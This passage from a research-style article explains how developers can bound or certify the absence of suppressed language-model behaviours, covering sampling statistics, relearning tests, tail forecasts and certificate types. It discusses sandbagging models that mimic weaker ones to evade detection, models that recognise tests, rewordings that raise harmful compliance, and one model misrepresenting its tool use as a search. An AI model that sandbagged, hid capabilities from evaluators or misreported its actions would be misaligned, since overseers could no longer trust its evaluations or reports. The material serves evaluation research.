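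Another behaviour didn't return. He and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and then suppressed this with general safety data. After the 6,000 reasoning examples, the share of harmful answers fell from 3.6% to 0.9% in the model suppressed by supervised fine-tuning, and stayed below 1% with GRPO and PEARL.

Training the suppressed models on insecure code again brought the harmful answers back. After 18,000 examples, harmful answers made up 14.8% of the total following supervised suppression, 6.3% following GRPO and 1.7% following PEARL. The original model, which had never had the behaviour, reached 26.5% after training on the same examples. Relearning a behaviour from its own training data is therefore very weak evidence that it was still there, unless the suppressed model relearns it faster than a model that never had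 it.

### Where sampling keeps an advantage

Taylor and colleagues point out that for open-ended work such as research, nobody may be able to write correct demonstrations for fine-tuning. They add that training a reasoning model on another model's solutions could disrupt how it reasons. Reinforcement learning avoids demonstrations but depends on sampling to find the first successes. If a model's hidden skill exceeds that of anyone available to demonstrate it, sampling many answers and checking them may be the only one of these tests that can start.

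Sampling also measures the model that people will use, whereas a fine-tuned copy's score is a poor guide to how often the original shows the behaviour. In the calculation above, a behaviour at one in 100,000 takes 6 units of training to restore and a behaviour at one in $10^{15}$ takes 18. A short training run could bring back either, and a tester might not notice the difference. But over a billion requests of the original model, users would see the first behaviour about 10,000 times and almost certainly never see the second.

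Which of the two tests matters more depends on who can change the weights. If a company serves a model through an interface that doesn't allow training, users encounter the behaviour at the rate found by sampling under the company's settings. A behaviour that only fine-tuning can restore is then a danger mainly if the weights leak. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the 16 training steps, so a low rate under sampling offers very little protection.

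## What sampling can certify about absence

A developer who samples many answers and never sees a suppressed behaviour can calculate an upper bound on how often it occurs. This bound holds only under the conditions of the test.

### The bound from a clean run

If each answer shows the behaviour independently with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ answers all lack it is $(1-p)^n$. A developer who wants 95% confidence rules out every $p$ that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest rate left is the solution of

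$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Clean answers | Highest rate not ruled out | Average events this allows in a million uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

Raising the confidence level to 99% only increases the bound to $4.6/n$. Halving the bound at a given confidence level requires twice as many answers.

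The test is also hard to pass. A single hit in 3 million answers raises the bound to 1.6 in a million. To have a 95% chance of producing no hits in that many answers, a model needs a true rate no higher than about 1 in 58 million. Repeating the test until a run has no hits invalidates the guarantee. A model with a true rate of exactly one in a million passes 5% of the time, so it will more likely than not pass at least once in 14 attempts.

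Scholten and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which also covers runs with hits. If $S$ of $n$ answers leak, the bound is

$$p_{\max} = B(1-\alpha;\; S+1,\; n-S)$$

where $B$ is a quantile of the beta distribution and $1-\alpha$ is the confidence level. With $S = 0$ it reduces to the formula above. At 95% confidence, 1,024 answers, the number they drew per question, give these bounds:

| Leaks in 1,024 answers | Observed rate | Upper bound |
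| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.29% |
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.46% |
| 3 | 0.29% | 0.76% |
| 10 | 0.98% | 1.65% |

Even a question with no leaks could therefore have a leak rate of about 1 in 340.

For scores that measure how much an answer reveals, Scholten and colleagues offer a second bound, which holds at every threshold at once. It adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/2n}$ to the observed share of answers above the threshold. With 1,024 answers this margin is 3.8 percentage points, so when no answer exceeds the threshold, the bound is 13 times weaker than the yes-or-no version. The margin shrinks only with the square root of $n$, and getting it down to one in a million would take about 1.5 trillion answers. Choosing one threshold in advance and counting the answers above it is therefore a better way to certify a very low rate.

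### What the bound is conditional on

The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that the tested answers come from the same process as the answers users will get, with the same prompts, decoding settings and weights. It also assumes that the judge recognises the behaviour. It makes no assumption about the shape of the model's output distribution.

Scholten and colleagues point out that their bounds apply to fixed inputs, so a clean run on one question gives no guarantee for a rewording of it.

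Decoding settings can matter just as much. In the worked example on temperature, raising it for the first token alone made a suppressed answer almost 400 times more frequent.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) distinguishes a failure from the observation of it, which makes the judge a separate source of error. If a judge catches a random half of all leaks, the bound doubles to $6/n$. If it never recognises leaks in a particular language, no number of samples can usefully bound how often those leaks occur. Conversely, a judge that wrongly flags one answer in 100,000 will flag about 30 in a clean run of 3 million, and somebody has to check them.

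The same work assumes a fixed version of the model and lists drift as a further uncertainty. A new system prompt or a shift in what users ask can change the rate even if the weights stay the same.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked a copy of GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The assumption that test conditions match real use therefore needs evidence, especially for a model suspected of sandbagging, although this result doesn't show that the model changed its behaviour when it recognised a test.

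### Why averages miss the worst prompts

Suppose a developer samples ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts and sees no failures. The average failure rate on those prompts is then at most 3 in 10,000, but for any single prompt, ten clean answers only rule out failure rates above 26%. The result is also weaker for prompts outside the test. If some kinds of prompt always produce the behaviour, drawing ten answers per prompt instead of one doesn't make the test more likely to include them. Such prompts could still make up 3 in 1,000 of what users ask.

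Failures tend to concentrate in a small set of inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found this pattern when it varied the details of school mathematics problems. Its method then learned to sample the failure-prone inputs more often, which allowed it to estimate overall error rates between 0.1% and 0.01% with a relative standard error of about 1%.

For safety-trained chat models, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests at T = 1. The table gives the share of requests with which each model complied:

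| Model | Greedy answer | At least once in 10,000 answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Judge errors could inflate the last column. A judge that wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000 would make 63% of requests look like failures, even for a model that never complied. But if all of Olmo's hits were false alarms, the judge's error rate would be about one in 50,000, which would account for only 18 of Llama 3.1 8B's 74 points. Repeated sampling therefore does seem to bring back compliance that safety training made rare, although the exact percentages are uncertain.

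Angell and colleagues then had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of complying was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most effective rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such differences somewhat, but the riskiest rewordings did produce harmful answers sooner under plain sampling.

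These probability estimates come from steering the model towards compliance and weighting each answer by how probable it was under the original model. This method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The smallest estimates are much less certain, because the plain sampling runs used for comparison had only 10,000 answers per request, too few to confirm a value such as $5 \times 10^{-12}$. An estimate can also be far too low if the steered model misses the wordings the original would use.

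### Forecasting the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues test a set of prompts and try to predict how bad the worst prompt would be in a much larger set. They start from each tested prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer to it shows the behaviour. This probability can be informative even when every sampled answer is a refusal, because the developer can compute the probability of a particular harmful answer directly.

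Their method extrapolates from the highest elicitation probabilities. It converts each probability $p$ to a score

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

and assumes that, among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line. This is how the upper tail of many common distributions behaves. The method fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it.

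In effect, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\log p$ for the worst prompt by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$, and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast shrinks it by a third again for every further tenfold increase:

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst |
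| --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

In this example, a test that samples one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly not find the behaviour, yet one of the 100,000 prompts in deployment would produce it once in 60 tries.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models and their base versions, they fitted the line on 100 to 1,000 prompts and used it to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence as a stand-in for the behaviour.

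The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The main method's forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The method is useful as a warning, but a single forecast is too unreliable to use as a bound.

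A smaller test sampled answers instead of using a fixed sentence, and counted those that contained a keyword for the substance. On 10,000 prompts to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted that some prompt would work more than half the time.

The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model. It also depends on only ten values, which can vary a lot between test sets. The experiments could check forecasts only for deployments small enough to test directly, so extrapolation to billions of prompts remains unconfirmed.

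#### What came next

Instead of using a fixed sentence, Angell and colleagues made their own estimates of the chance of any harmful answer. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst-case risk among the other 70%, and did so fairly accurately. But they split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had rewordings in both groups, and new requests would be a harder test.

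*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) splits the training tasks into a small set for fitting the forecast and a large set that stands in for deployment. It then trains agents so that the forecast from the small set holds on the large one.

Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, cut off real conversations with an earlier model after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and after release the researchers ran the same grader on real traffic. Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and actual rates correlated strongly (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

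In one forecast, the simulation greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the test environment and the real one. A larger sample would have reduced random error but not the error caused by such differences.

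They also calculated how rare a new kind of misbehaviour could be before they would miss it. With about 700,000 replies, the threshold was 0.003%, nearly seven times the $3/n$ bound. It is higher because they cautiously assumed that their auditing process needs ten examples to recognise a new behaviour, and that the guarantee has to cover up to ten such behaviours at once. They add that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of missing it would be about 90%.

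### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Some researchers try to estimate rates below $1/n$ without having to observe the behaviour in a sample. The main early study is *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They estimated how often a random input would make a given token the top choice of a small transformer with one, two or four layers. The true probabilities ranged from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-9}$.

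One approach is importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the target token and then corrects for this search. The other extrapolates from activations by splitting each input's final activation into a part that makes the target token more likely and a remainder, then combining parts from different inputs. With 10,000 inputs, this gives 100 million combinations, including some far rarer than anything in the sample. But it assumes that the two parts vary independently, so it may include combinations that no real input would produce.

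Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and that both beat plain sampling. Parulekar and Liu later qualified that ranking, noting that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no suitable input and so estimates their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton's comparison had also adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

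Parulekar and Liu's own method also works on activations. It divides a rare event into stages, each fairly likely given the last. If one candidate in ten passes each of nine stages, the event has a probability of $10^{-9}$, but a few dozen candidates per stage are enough to produce some successes. Between stages, Langevin steps with a Metropolis–Hastings test vary the surviving candidates.

When over- and underestimates counted equally, this method beat extrapolation on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate, which is the better error for a safety certificate. But unlike a Clopper–Pearson bound, which lies above the true rate at its stated confidence, neither method guarantees that its estimate does.

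#### Methods for larger models

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply the same idea of stages to models they can only query. They draw a random point in a low-dimensional space, convert it to a string of tokens, and use that as the prompt. They then move towards prompts that produce longer or more repetitive answers. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated the probability of extreme cases on ten open models, and of very long answers on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

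The method suits length and repetition because an answer can be partway to the threshold. There is usually no such partial progress towards a suppressed fact, just as there is none with the yes-or-no guides in the section on text samplers. The probabilities also apply only to the artificial prompt distribution. Eshra and colleagues describe them as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

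*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) studies rare answers to a single prompt and identifies a circular problem in guiding the search for them. The ideal guide would give, for every unfinished answer, the probability that it ends in the rare behaviour. Before the first token, that probability is the rate $p$ that the researchers want to estimate. Learning the guide from ordinary samples is no easier, because the behaviour appears only once per $1/p$ draws on average.

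ARC is working on estimates that need no samples. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that uses a network's weights to approximate how a distribution of inputs changes from layer to layer. With as much computation as plain sampling needs to draw $N$ samples, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$ to within 30%. So far it works only on simple networks with random, untrained weights. Training creates specific patterns that the approximation leaves out, and a suppressed behaviour would come from those patterns.

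### Three certificates

A developer who reports that a behaviour is absent could be offering a *rate certificate*, a *budget certificate* or an *inability certificate*.

Sampling can fully support a rate certificate, which states that the behaviour appears in at most a given share of answers under stated conditions. The developer needs enough clean answers for the $3/n$ bound, prompts that represent real use, the deployed settings, a judge with known error rates, and a record of every run. The certificate no longer applies if any of the conditions changes.

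A budget certificate is a claim that someone with given access and resources would probably fail to produce the behaviour. Sampling is enough to support this claim if the searcher can only repeat fixed prompts, but the developer needs many more samples than the searcher. For $k$ draws to have at most a 5% chance of success, the probability per draw, $p$, must be below about $0.051/k$. Showing that at 95% confidence takes about $58k$ clean answers. Certifying one prompt against 1,000 attempts therefore takes about 58,000 clean answers to that prompt.

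Most searchers can do more than repeat a prompt. Someone who can write the start of the model's answer can easily get even a door code that is far too improbable to find by sampling. A budget certificate therefore requires actual searches that use the access it covers, including rewording, guided search and, if the searcher could train the model, fine-tuning.

A claim that a behaviour is absent also needs evidence that the search would have found it in a model that had it. Before the auditors in Taylor and colleagues' game could train the models, they did so badly that finding nothing would have been poor evidence of absence. Running the same search on a few password-locked models would give a rough idea of how much it misses.

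An inability certificate is a claim that the model lacks the behaviour altogether, so that no prompt, sampler or small change to the weights would elicit it more easily than from a model that never had it. Sampling alone cannot support this claim. If the behaviour never appears in the samples, it could still occur at a small rate. A deeper problem is that a capable model could imitate a weaker one perfectly unless it saw a password. The two models would have the same output distribution on every prompt without the password, so no test of their answers to those prompts could tell them apart, even with unlimited samples.

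In practice, imitation is imperfect but can be good enough to avoid detection. Taylor and colleagues found sandbagging models harder to detect when they had learned from a weaker model's actual outputs than when they had learned from instructions to underperform. Training a model to match the weaker model's token probabilities, as well as its chosen tokens, also helped it avoid detection by tests based on its answers.

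Evidence that a model is incapable of a behaviour has to come from something other than sampling. One source is the training data, if the developer can show that it never included the relevant material. Another is a comparison showing that fine-tuning restores the behaviour no faster than it teaches it to a retrained control. Even then, a different kind of training might bring the behaviour back. In practice, most claims of inability show only that the behaviour did not appear within a large testing budget.

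### Served models and public weights

A company that serves a model with fixed decoding settings controls most of the conditions in a rate certificate, with the main exception being the prompts. It can rule out high temperatures and prevent users from writing the start of the model's answer. It can also keep sampling real traffic and fix the model if the rate rises.

Once the weights are public, whoever runs the model chooses all the conditions, so a rate certificate covers only accidental harm under the default settings. The developer also can't withdraw a copy after finding a problem.

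One advantage of public weights is that outsiders can check the claims. Methods like Angell and colleagues' need access to the weights, and can estimate rates that would take a very large number of queries to measure on a served model. Outsiders can therefore verify a rate certificate most easily for models with public weights, although the certificate offers the least protection for those models.

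### What developers and regulators ask for

Official and company documents mostly ask testers to elicit as much of a model's ability as they can, rather than to bound how often a behaviour occurs. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks companies that sign its safety chapter to use methods that minimise under-elicitation and the risk of sandbagging, such as fine-tuning, prompt engineering and more computation per answer. It also says testers should at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers. This amounts to a budget certificate, but the code sets no general minimum number of attempts.

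The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* similarly asked researchers to show that they could not get useful results with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's. It also told them to assume that someone might steal the weights, and so to test models without the safety training that could hide an ability.

OpenAI has begun to add evidence about how often behaviours occur to its safety review before release. Its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes simulated deployment as a complement to the review's targeted evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

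Its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, also include results on "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these results with real traffic. For extremist content, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all had an unsafe rate of 0.0% on the challenging prompts. In real use, the measured rate was 0.1 unsafe replies per 100,000 for GPT-5 and 4.6 for GPT-5.4. Even the higher rate is too low for a few thousand ordinary prompts to detect reliably, so the zeros don't contradict it. A reader needs to know how many answers a zero is based on to turn it into an upper bound on the unsafe rate. Applying that bound to real use also requires knowing how the prompts differ from what users ask.
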